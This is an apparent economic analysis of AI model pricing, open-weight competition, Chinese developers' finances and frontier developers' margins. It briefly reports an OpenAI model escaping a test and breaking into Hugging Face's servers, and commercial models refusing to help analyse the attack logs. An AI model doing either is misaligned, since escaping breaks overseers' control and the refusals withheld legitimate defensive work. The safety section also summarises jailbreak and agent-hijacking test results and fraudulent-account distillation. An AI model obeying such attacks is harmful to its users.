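Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, shows how strong the incentive can be. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on an unnamed source, that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June as customers used its AI agents more. At minus 50%, Harvey was spending $1.50 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue. In August it released Tenet, which it made by training Kimi K3 further on legal work. Harvey's margin turned positive after that launch and other changes, so the improvement can't all be attributed to Tenet.

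Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes how the company trained the model, rewarding it for good legal work and for using fewer tokens. The training ran on about 150 Nvidia chips for two months. At an assumed $5 per chip per hour, that is about $1.1 million for computing, not counting staff or data. For reviewing large sets of documents, Harvey trained a different open model, GLM-5.2, and reports better answers than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth of the cost.

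Tenet came first on Harvey's own contracts benchmark and second on its broader legal one. On the broader benchmark, it fully completed almost twice as many tasks as the original K3, a rise of 9 percentage points. That implies a success rate of just under 20%, which leaves plenty of room for the developer of a better model to charge more. Constantin reports that Anthropic made a similar point to investors, reminding them on a slide that Harvey still needed Opus for its hardest tasks.

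Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had another reason to build its own model. It depends on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also its competitors, as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains. Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The next version, Composer 2.5, matched Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on some coding tests, including one of Cursor's own, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Its standard version cost 50 cents per million input tokens, a tenth of GPT-5.5's price, and $2.50 per million output tokens, a twelfth of GPT-5.5's price. In September 2026, OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor after SpaceX bought the company.

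Big technology companies now build routing into their products. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Google's Gemini agent chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job, and that Microsoft has released a small model that only routes requests. If routers like these spread, customers will no longer need a team of engineers to avoid overpaying.

### How much do customers use open models?

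Nagle and Yue found that open models processed only about 21% of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and earned about 4% of the revenue. This was despite costing roughly a sixth as much as closed models and scoring about 90% as well on science questions. Even when prices and scores were similar, open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones.

Some customers were paying more for a model that did worse on the tests. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both science questions and coding, and cost 18 cents per million input tokens against $2. GPT-4.1 still had far more use. The cap therefore needs another term:

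frontier price ≤ open price + extra value of its answer + everything else the customer would lose by switching

Customers who knew about the cheaper open alternative but still chose GPT-4.1 valued its other advantages at $1.82 or more per million input tokens. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was both better and cheaper. They extrapolated from a service with about 1% of the market or less, so the figure is only a rough indication of the possible savings.

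Nagle and Yue list possible reasons for staying but could not measure how much each one matters:

- Benchmarks may miss qualities that matter at work, such as reliability.
- Companies have built their software and instructions around the habits of one model.
- An established supplier offers someone to hold responsible when things go wrong.
- Managers feel safer choosing a famous name.
- Some customers worry about where their data goes.

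The last worry is sometimes mistaken. A Chinese model running on an American host's computers does not send the customer's data to its developer, but Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed queries might reach foreign agents anyway. Alderson adds in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that large developers sign binding commitments on confidentiality and quality of service, which many customers will pay for.

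Trust can also push customers toward open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded. Palazzolo's *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* reports that developers who had built on Fable 5 felt burned after Anthropic had to withdraw it in June 2026.

Use of open models has since grown a great deal, at least among customers who can switch easily. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that in July 2026 they processed 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens for which the model was known. Their share of revenue was surely much smaller. It would be about 27% if open models still cost a sixth as much per token as closed ones, and about 18% if they cost a tenth as much.

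Ordinary companies have switched to open models much less. Nolan reports that 6.1% of the businesses that buy AI on Ramp's platform paid for services that host open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, and that Ramp's economist saw no reduction yet in spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

Open models can limit prices even when their use is low. Patience writes that they "don't need to win market share to set the price". Alderson compares them to generic drugs, whose availability makes the original manufacturer cut its price. Alderson also expects that if frontier developers raised prices fivefold, a huge number of customers would switch to open models.

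There is little direct evidence for this effect. Nagle and Yue calculated that if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that scored as well, total spending on OpenRouter would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5%, partly because some closed models were already very cheap. But the calculation assumes that closed developers would not change their prices, which Alderson doubts.

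### Why do companies give models away?

Training a capable model is expensive, but publishing its weights can make sense for a company that sells something customers need alongside the model.

Nvidia is the clearest case of a company that can profit from giving models away. It publishes its own models and sells the chips that run most AI models, and as Stratechery observes, those chips earn money whichever model runs on them. A free model lowers the price of tokens, so customers buy more of them and hosts need more chips. Hypothetically, if a free model cost $500 million to make and led to $2 billion of extra chip sales at a 60% margin, Nvidia would gain $700 million without charging for the model. The company is clearly investing in open models. According to Nolan, it was reported in August 2026 to have agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site from which most people download open models, for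 $12.9 billion.

Amazon has a similar reason to give models away. Its cloud business earns money when customers rent its computers to run a free model.

Meta's motive is harder to trace. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, a closed frontier model, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience points out that Meta makes no money directly from either and has no cloud business. Most of its income comes from advertising, so it can use good models in its own apps, and a collapse in token prices would cost it little but badly hurt companies that depend on selling tokens. Only Meta knows how much this influenced its decision.

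*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face to estimate the incentives for openness across many developers. It models developers choosing how open to make a model and software makers choosing which model to build on. The short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, so the paper concludes that developers must be counting on longer-term gains. This method infers developers' expectations from their behaviour, so any developers who misjudged the benefits would appear to be planning for the long term.

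Governments could also pay for open models to restrain prices. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that middle-sized powers keep the market competitive by pooling money and talent for a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier.

Moonshot has no chip, cloud or advertising business that gains when tokens are cheap, so it has to earn money from tokens and licences. That probably explains why K3's weights came with conditions.

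## Why can low-cost developers sell so cheaply, and will it last?

In February 2026 the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5 at $1 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens. Anthropic was charging $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Epoch AI's weighting gives blended prices of $1.55 and $10, so Zhipu's tokens cost less than a sixth as much.

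Zhipu may have sold its tokens cheaply because they cost less to produce, because it spent less on developing the model, or because it was selling at a loss. Frontier developers can copy a cheaper way of serving a model and keep their margins at a lower price. They can't match a rival that sells at a loss without losing money too, but the rival can do so only while its funding lasts.

### The price war of May 2024

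Chinese developers had already cut prices to almost nothing once. In May 2024 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, offered its model at about a hundredth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Within about two weeks, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had advertised its Doubao model as 99.3% cheaper than the industry norm, Alibaba had cut prices by 97%, and Baidu had made its main models free, according to 心怡 (2026) in *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (roughly, "the bigger the capital spending, the shorter the lead").

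Giving away a model costs far more than giving away ordinary software, because the cost of serving it grows with use. ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu could bear that cost because they also rent out computing power, and customers who come for a free model may rent some of it. The three companies combine their model sales with those of much larger businesses in their reports, so the size of this subsidy is unknown. Start-ups had no such business. 心怡 reports that their serving costs were higher than the big companies' prices, so a start-up that matched those prices lost money on every sale.

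One of them was 01.AI, founded by Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China. It stopped training very large models in January 2025, and the team joined Alibaba's cloud division.

Zhipu stayed in, and its accounts record what happened to the business of selling access to its models over the internet.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11.9 | 31.0% |
| 2024 | 48.5 | 3.4% |
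| First half of 2025 | 29.1 | −0.4% |
| Second half of 2025 | 161.3 | 22.4% |
| First half of 2026 | 825.2 | 24.6% |

Zhipu's gross margin nearly vanished in the year of the price war, so its prices must have fallen faster than its costs. The 2023 margin was based on less than $2 million of sales, though, so it may not have lasted even without a price war. Zhipu attributed the recovery to more efficient serving, economies of scale and price increases in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its formal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

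### What does a token cost to serve?

In March 2025, DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for one day, when its models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Serving them cost $87,072, assuming each Nvidia chip rents for $2 an hour, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. That is about 11 cents per million tokens. If DeepSeek had charged the price of R1, its reasoning model, for every token, its revenue that day would have been $562,027.

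(562,027 − 87,072) ÷ 87,072 = 5.45, or 545%

DeepSeek called this its theoretical "cost profit margin". Gross margin, which divides by revenue instead of cost, would be 84.5%.

DeepSeek acknowledged that it earned much less than this theoretical revenue because it charged less for its V3 model than for R1, gave discounts at night and let people use its website and app for free. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) stressed that the profit was only potential. But DeepSeek needed only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to pay for that day's computing, so its low prices could easily have covered the cost of serving its models. The estimate leaves out training, research and salaries.

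Efficient design is a large part of why serving costs so little. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which have many blocks of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to SemiAnalysis. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them per token. Zhipu sells it for a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2 and reports that it does better on benchmarks.

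Developers also save money by processing text with less memory. *How DeepSeek Did It* describes how DeepSeek compressed attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, so that it uses less of the chip's memory. Zhipu reports that it halved its deployment cost by making its model attend to only part of a long text.

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, attributes this work on efficient design to a shortage of chips. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," she said, as quoted by Fortune (2026). But the Chinese developers have published most of these methods, so frontier developers can use them too. Efficient design is therefore a better explanation for low token prices in general than for price differences between companies.

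Caching matters more for agents. On the day DeepSeek described, 56% of the input came from its cache. In April 2026 it launched V4 Flash at 14 cents for new input, 28 cents for output and 0.28 cents for cached input, according to Woolf. Cached input therefore cost a fiftieth as much as new input, while OpenAI and Anthropic typically charged a tenth. The invented bug fix with 100 steps would cost 6 cents on V4 Flash, but 17 cents if DeepSeek charged a tenth for cached input.

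Cheap hosting is only a small part of why these developers can charge less. If DeepSeek had paid $4 an hour for each chip instead of $2, its serving cost would have risen by only 11 cents per million tokens, while the price gap between GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 was more than $8. Zhipu now serves models on a cluster of over 100,000 Chinese-made chips, and says that for coding they are about as cost-effective as imported ones. Using domestic chips secures Zhipu's supply but gives it no price advantage over a rival using Nvidia's.

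Zhipu's claims about its costs need some care. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that serving cost per token had fallen 80% since the start of the year and that its average API price had risen about 101%. If both changes had applied to all its token sales, a gross margin of 19% would have risen above 90%. The actual margin was 24.6%. Perhaps both changes came late in the period, or subscribers on flat monthly plans used far more tokens than they paid for.

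### Who pays for the research?

Zhipu and MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they publish accounts. The table covers the first half of 2026, with Zhipu's figures converted to dollars.

| Million dollars | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 142 | 117 |
| Cost of sales | 105 | 96 |
| Research and development | 317 | 297 |
| Marketing and administration | 42 | 57 |
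| Total costs ÷ revenue | 3.3 | 3.9 |

MiniMax and Zhipu both charge enough to cover their cost of sales, but they have very little left for research. Gross profit would have covered 7% of MiniMax's research and development spending and 12% of Zhipu's. Investors and lenders paid for nearly all the rest.

Zhipu would have had to charge 3.3 times as much to break even on the same sales. At that multiple, GLM-5's blended price would be about $5, half the price of Opus 4.6. By this rough estimate, Zhipu's willingness to lose money accounts for a factor of 3.3 in a price gap of 6.5. The remaining factor of two comes from everything else, including efficient design, cheaper staff, and Opus 4.6 being a stronger model.

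Zhipu's true break-even price could be higher than calculated, because many customers would leave if prices tripled. But Zhipu's revenue grew fivefold in a year, and if sales keep growing faster than research spending, each token will need to cover less of that spending, which would lower the break-even price.

The price gap also depends on which rival model is used for comparison. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks.

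Low-cost models may look cheaper to develop than they are. 心怡 cites about $5.6 million for training DeepSeek's V3, a small fraction of outside estimates for GPT-4. The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and failed experiments. MiniMax spent $253 million on research and development in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). Low-cost developers still spend far less than Anthropic, which spent $9.7 billion on research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 33 times MiniMax's entire research budget for the period.

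### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers commonly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor distils their models, because their terms of service forbid it.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based this on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

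Anthropic did not publish the underlying data, and it has an interest in the matter. It argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for limiting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

The dispute became political in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). A day before the accusation, Moonshot had denied distilling Claude and attributed K3's improvement to its own model design. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) reports that researchers outside the company also pointed to the lack of evidence.

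The release dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June and withdrew it for part of that month, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Moonshot would have had only a few weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them, far too little time to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model but perhaps enough to improve one. For comparison, Zhipu says it made GLM-5.3 with the same design and size as GLM-5.2 and a month of extra late-stage training. GLM-5.3 completed over 50% more tasks than GLM-5.2 on Zhipu's own coding test.

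China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and defended distillation as a widespread practice in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry repeated this in September after several US agencies issued a joint advisory, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

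The ministry is right that American companies also use other companies' models to train their own. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, Fortune reports.

If Anthropic's account is correct, the answers would have been cheap to collect. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have cost about $780,000 in total at Opus 4.5's list price, assuming each used 2,000 input and 2,000 output tokens. Anthropic says distillation gives competitors capabilities at "a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently, but it doesn't estimate that fraction. The saving could be hundreds of times the cost of the answers.

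Even large savings on research would not directly explain low prices, because these companies don't charge enough to recover their research costs. If MiniMax had needed twice the research budget, it would probably have kept its prices the same and reported a bigger loss, for as long as investors allowed it. Distillation lowers the cost of serving a model only when it lets a smaller model do the work of a larger one.

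Its more important effect may be to shorten the time before rivals match a frontier developer's new capability.

### Do low-cost developers save money on safety?

The independent tests that directly compare developers favour the American leaders. When CAISI's 2025 evaluation used a common jailbreak (wording that gets around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but bias in the choice of tests seems unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

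Cisco, an American networking company, got a similar result in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of 50 harmful prompts. However, Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, failed to block 96% of them, and Meta could have afforded better safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade developers on their safety practices. In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored in the D range, but so did Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, so low grades don't always go with low prices or thin profits.

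These results are at least a year old, and the developers have since replaced the models. Zhipu describes considerably more safety work in its 2026 results. It says outside teams assess a model's riskiest abilities before it publishes the weights, it runs automated jailbreak tests, and only verified researchers can use the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. That last restriction is weak for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Zhipu also used its models to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in other organisations' software, which helps defenders but doesn't measure what an attacker could do with the same models.

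MiniMax's review of the same period, in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), discusses products, efficiency and growth but does not mention safety testing. Neither company reports safety spending separately from the rest of its research.

Anthropic warns that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a company copying coding skills has little reason to copy refusals, but Anthropic offers no test results. DeepSeek does seem to put effort into controlling what its models say about politics. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to write acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

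Fewer refusals can also make a model more useful. 心怡 describes how, in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Commercial American models refused to help analyse the attack logs because of their safety limits, so GLM-5.2, running locally, analysed them instead.

Skimping on safety can't explain most of the price gap, because even a much more expensive safety programme would leave most of it in place. Suppose Zhipu had hired 100 more safety staff at its average pay and added safety filters that raised its total cost of sales by 25%. In the first half of 2026 this would have cost about 225 million yuan, or 24% of its revenue. Zhipu could have covered this by raising the blended price of GLM-5 from $1.55 to $1.92, which is still less than a fifth of the price of Opus 4.6.

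Delay would cost Zhipu far more. It released six versions of its GLM model in about 11 months, an average of a little over two months apart. Two extra months of testing per version could have nearly doubled that gap, and Zhipu says that every sharp rise in its revenue came after its models improved.

### Will the low prices last?

Many Chinese developers raised prices after the price war had reduced the number of competitors. In August 2025 a Chinese technology publication found that over 70% of 17 developers were charging more, according to 心怡, and DeepSeek raised its output price by 50%. Zhipu raised its API prices by 67% to 100% with GLM-5 in February 2026. It also raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30%, for new subscribers only (Li and Cash, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Zhipu hikes prices for coding plan as demand rises*).

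Price increases did not seem to deter Zhipu's customers. Its API prices rose 83% over the first quarter of 2026 while request volume rose 400%, according to Mo and Chen, and in April it charged another 8% to 17% more for its next model, GLM-5.1. AlgeriaTech's *The Price War Is Over. The Revenue War Has Begun* (2026) concluded that the era of very low prices was ending. In July, Moonshot priced Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the usual price of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Its output price was more than three times that of GLM-5.2 and 17 times that of DeepSeek V4.

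The truce was over by the end of August, when Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices again, according to Mo and Baptista. Zhipu also had a much cheaper model of its own, GLM-5.3-Flash. In October Moonshot replaced K3 as its flagship with K3.1 Pro, priced at $2 and $10. Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) gives the same list price for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5.

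In January, Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, predicted that American companies would have to join in price competition that sacrifices profit, CGTN (2026) reports. Zhipu was then charging a seventh of its rivals' prices. American developers have since sharply cut the prices of their smaller and mid-priced models, while the best Chinese models have become more expensive, so the two groups' prices now overlap in the middle of the market.

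The cheapest models can probably stay cheap, since a price of a few cents can cover the cost of serving an efficient small model. Prices that depend on the developer running at a loss are less likely to last. At the end of June, MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets, enough to cover a little over two years of losses at the rate of the first half. Zhipu had about 4 billion yuan in cash, enough for roughly a year, and owed banks 2.2 billion yuan. Both companies are growing fast and may raise more money. Alibaba and ByteDance can keep prices low for longer because they earn money from other businesses.

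## Have falling prices cut the profits of the leading developers?

Cheap models have not yet caused a collapse in Anthropic's or OpenAI's profits, though they have probably reduced Anthropic's margin. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though price cuts and discounts lowered it by about $600 million. Some of its biggest price cuts came too late in the third quarter to have their full effect on that quarter's accounts. OpenAI cut prices more aggressively and its revenue grew slightly faster, but it lost more money than in the quarter before.

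### Why a lower price need not mean a lower profit

Suppose a developer sells a million tokens for $10 and spends $4 on serving them, and competition then pushes the price down to $6. The table shows what happens if better chips and software reduce the serving cost to $1.60 in the same period, and if they don't.

| Per million tokens | Before | After, with cheaper serving | After, with the same serving cost |
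|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10.00 | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Serving cost | $4.00 | $1.60 | $4.00 |
| Gross profit | $6.00 | $4.40 | $2.00 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 73% | 33% |
| Sales needed for the same total gross profit | | 1.36 times as many | 3 times as many |

The last row is the old gross profit divided by the new one, so 6.00 ÷ 4.40 = 1.36.

With cheaper serving, the gross margin rises but the developer earns less on each token. If it sells only 20% more tokens, its total gross profit falls by 12%. A company with a rising gross margin may therefore have less money for research and safety work than before.

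Cheaper serving also does less to offset price cuts when the margin is already high. If a developer charges $10 and spends $1.50 on serving, a $2 price cut lowers its profit per token even if serving becomes free, so it has to sell more tokens to earn the same profit. Anthropic seems to be in roughly this position.

### How much more do customers buy when prices fall?

Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity stays the same at every price,

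new sales ÷ old sales = (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

At an elasticity of 1, customers respond to a price cut by buying just enough more to keep revenue the same. In the example, the developer's profit rises if the serving cost falls and the elasticity is above 0.61. If the serving cost stays the same, profit rises only if the elasticity is above 2.15.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity from OpenRouter's data. A simple comparison gave 0.55, which understates customers' sensitivity to price because better models both cost more and sell more. The researchers got 1.11 when they compared hosts that sold the same open-weight model on the same day, allowing for lasting differences between the hosts.

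At a price elasticity of demand of 1.11, cutting the price from $10 to $6 would increase sales 1.76-fold. The developer's gross profit would rise by 29% if serving also became cheaper and fall by 41% if it didn't.

Demand across the whole market probably responds less than this. A host that cuts its price takes customers from other hosts of the same model, but if every developer cuts prices together, customers have less reason to switch. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that lower prices raise total spending in the short run. If the elasticity were 0.5, an illustrative figure, sales would rise 1.29-fold and the developer would lose 5% of its gross profit even with lower serving costs. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response may not reflect customers' choices.

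The long-run response could be larger, because the estimate measures day-to-day changes and companies need time to build products around a cheaper model. Token use has grown enormously from year to year, though some of that growth is due to better models.

Another analysis of OpenRouter data, whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, put the elasticity at almost exactly 1, which means total revenue stays about the same when prices fall. It concluded that price competition is zero-sum, since one developer can gain revenue only at another's expense. Each developer can still have a reason to cut its price to attract its rivals' customers, even if all of them would earn more by holding prices steady.

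### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's filings are the clearest record of a frontier developer's profits during the price cuts. The table uses figures from the filings as quoted by Rijo and in *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Some figures for the first two quarters come from subtracting or dividing the published totals.

| 2026, billion dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
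|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.39 | 5.56 | 9.86 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |

Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations. It fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Adjusted profit still rose, from about $2.2 billion to about $2.5 billion, because revenue grew by 47%.

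Nearly all of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the third quarter came from convertible notes, a form of debt that investors can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's value rises, accounting rules treat the notes as a larger liability, although the company pays out no cash. We can therefore learn little about prices from the loss. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the first nine months of the year, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

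Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic attributed the $600 million reduction in revenue to lower prices on new model versions and to contract discounts. The reduction is about 3.4% of what Anthropic would have earned by selling the same tokens at the old prices. With that revenue, its adjusted profit would have been about $3.1 billion, an 18% margin. By this rough calculation, lower prices account for about three of the four percentage points by which the margin fell.

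Anthropic mainly blames expensive short-term computing, on which it spent $5.0 billion. It doesn't disclose how much more this cost than computing under its multi-year deals. If the premium was 25%, the company paid an extra $1 billion, which would have reduced its profit by more than the price cuts did. Price cuts and expensive computing could both have reduced profit, because the company's other costs could have grown more slowly than its sales and offset part of the loss.

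Lower prices may also have raised Anthropic's computing bill. Customers who pay less per token use more tokens, and Anthropic then needs more machines at short notice. But some customers would have left if Anthropic had kept its old prices while OpenAI cut its own, so the company could not have kept the whole $600 million.

The third quarter includes only part of the effect of the price cuts. Sonnet 5 sold at its lower price throughout, but Fable 5.1's lower price for cached input applied for 30 of the 92 days, and Opus 5.5's lower price applied for nine. The fourth quarter will include all three cuts for the full three months, plus most of the effect of October's 90% cut to the price of Haiku.

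Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz mostly blames the quality of its models. He writes that users disliked several recent versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He adds that demand may also dip in the summer. If he is right, Anthropic lost business because a rival frontier developer had a better product, and cheap models had little to do with it.

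### What does the 85% margin measure?

After Anthropic filed its accounts, Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, drew attention to a margin far above anything in the table. The figure is almost certainly the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and, as Kahn reported, spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to them:

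(16.3 − 2.4) ÷ 16.3 = 85%

This margin leaves out the cost of research, staff and model training. It may also leave out some direct costs of sales, such as fees to cloud companies that resell Claude, so the true gross margin could be lower.

In the third quarter Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing, including training. Computing therefore took 58 cents of every dollar of revenue and left 42 cents for everything else, down from 52 cents in the second quarter. Revenue per dollar of computing was still much higher than in early 2025, when it was about 40 cents, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026).

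Computing cost a total of $8.9 billion in the first half, so serving customers accounted for a little over a quarter of it. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure is higher than this total, so it probably includes other research costs such as salaries.

Before the filing, outsiders estimated a much lower margin. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, inferred a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter from data on Anthropic's computing. That is closer to the 52% left after paying for all computing than to 85%, which suggests that PitchBook counted some training as a cost of sales.

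Anthropic could cut its prices by far more than half before the average token sold for less than it costs to serve. But in the third quarter, a 15% fall in average prices with no increase in usage would have eliminated its adjusted operating profit. Anthropic would then have had to cut other spending or pay for it with investors' money.

When serving margins are high, price cuts also come mostly out of profit. Opus 5.5's price per token is 20% lower than Opus 5's. If its serving cost per token also fell by 20%, Anthropic needs to sell 25% more tokens to earn the same gross profit.

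### OpenAI loses money on a much larger scale

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaked accounts and press reports about documents for investors.

| Period | Revenue (billion dollars) | Operating loss (billion dollars) | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.1 | 20.9 | $1.60 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7 | 9.3 | $1.63 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | 10.1 (adjusted) | $1.50 |
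| Third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | 10.9 (adjusted) | $1.09 |

According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the 2025 figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The first-quarter figures come from 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局* (roughly, "OpenAI's price war: history has already written the ending"). The later figures come from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

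The adjusted losses leave out pay in shares, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) (roughly, "OpenAI's quarterly revenue jumps nearly 50% to $10 billion, but losses are still growing"). Including that pay, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. OpenAI has not published its margin on serving customers, so outsiders cannot separate what it earns on tokens from what it spends on research. According to the accounts, about half of its $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, which sells it computing and owns part of it.

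Price cuts did not create these losses. OpenAI was already losing $1.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025, and that loss shrank to $1.09 in the quarter when it cut prices hardest. Bloomberg, as summarised by Dina, reports that its revenue recovered because of new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into agents. Its business with companies doubled in the quarter and now provides more than half of its revenue, 金融界 reports. But OpenAI's total costs rose by $4.1 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so growth has not yet reduced the amount it needs from investors.

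华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site, compares price cuts funded by falling costs with price cuts funded by investors. Amazon's cloud business lowered its prices more than 100 times between 2006 and 2018 and remained profitable because its costs fell too. OpenAI was losing billions as it cut prices, so the site suspects that investors were paying for the cuts, which would have to stop when the money ran out. But it also mentions a report that OpenAI had halved its serving cost with a technique kept secret from most of its staff.

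An operating loss doesn't show that a company sells its tokens for less than they cost to serve. Anthropic lost more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, as Peterson (2026) notes in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*. It lost over $1.70 per dollar of revenue, a worse ratio than OpenAI's, yet it made an operating profit by the second quarter of 2026. Both companies' losses included heavy spending on models they had not yet sold.

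By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending 85 cents for every dollar of revenue and OpenAI was spending $2.09, on their adjusted figures. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI serves far more consumers, many of whom pay nothing, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Anthropic's lead in revenue is also smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

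### Google and Meta can pay for models with other profits

Neither Google nor Meta reports a separate profit for its models, so it is hard to see from outside how falling token prices affect their AI work. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so falling prices can't threaten their survival in the way they could threaten Anthropic's.

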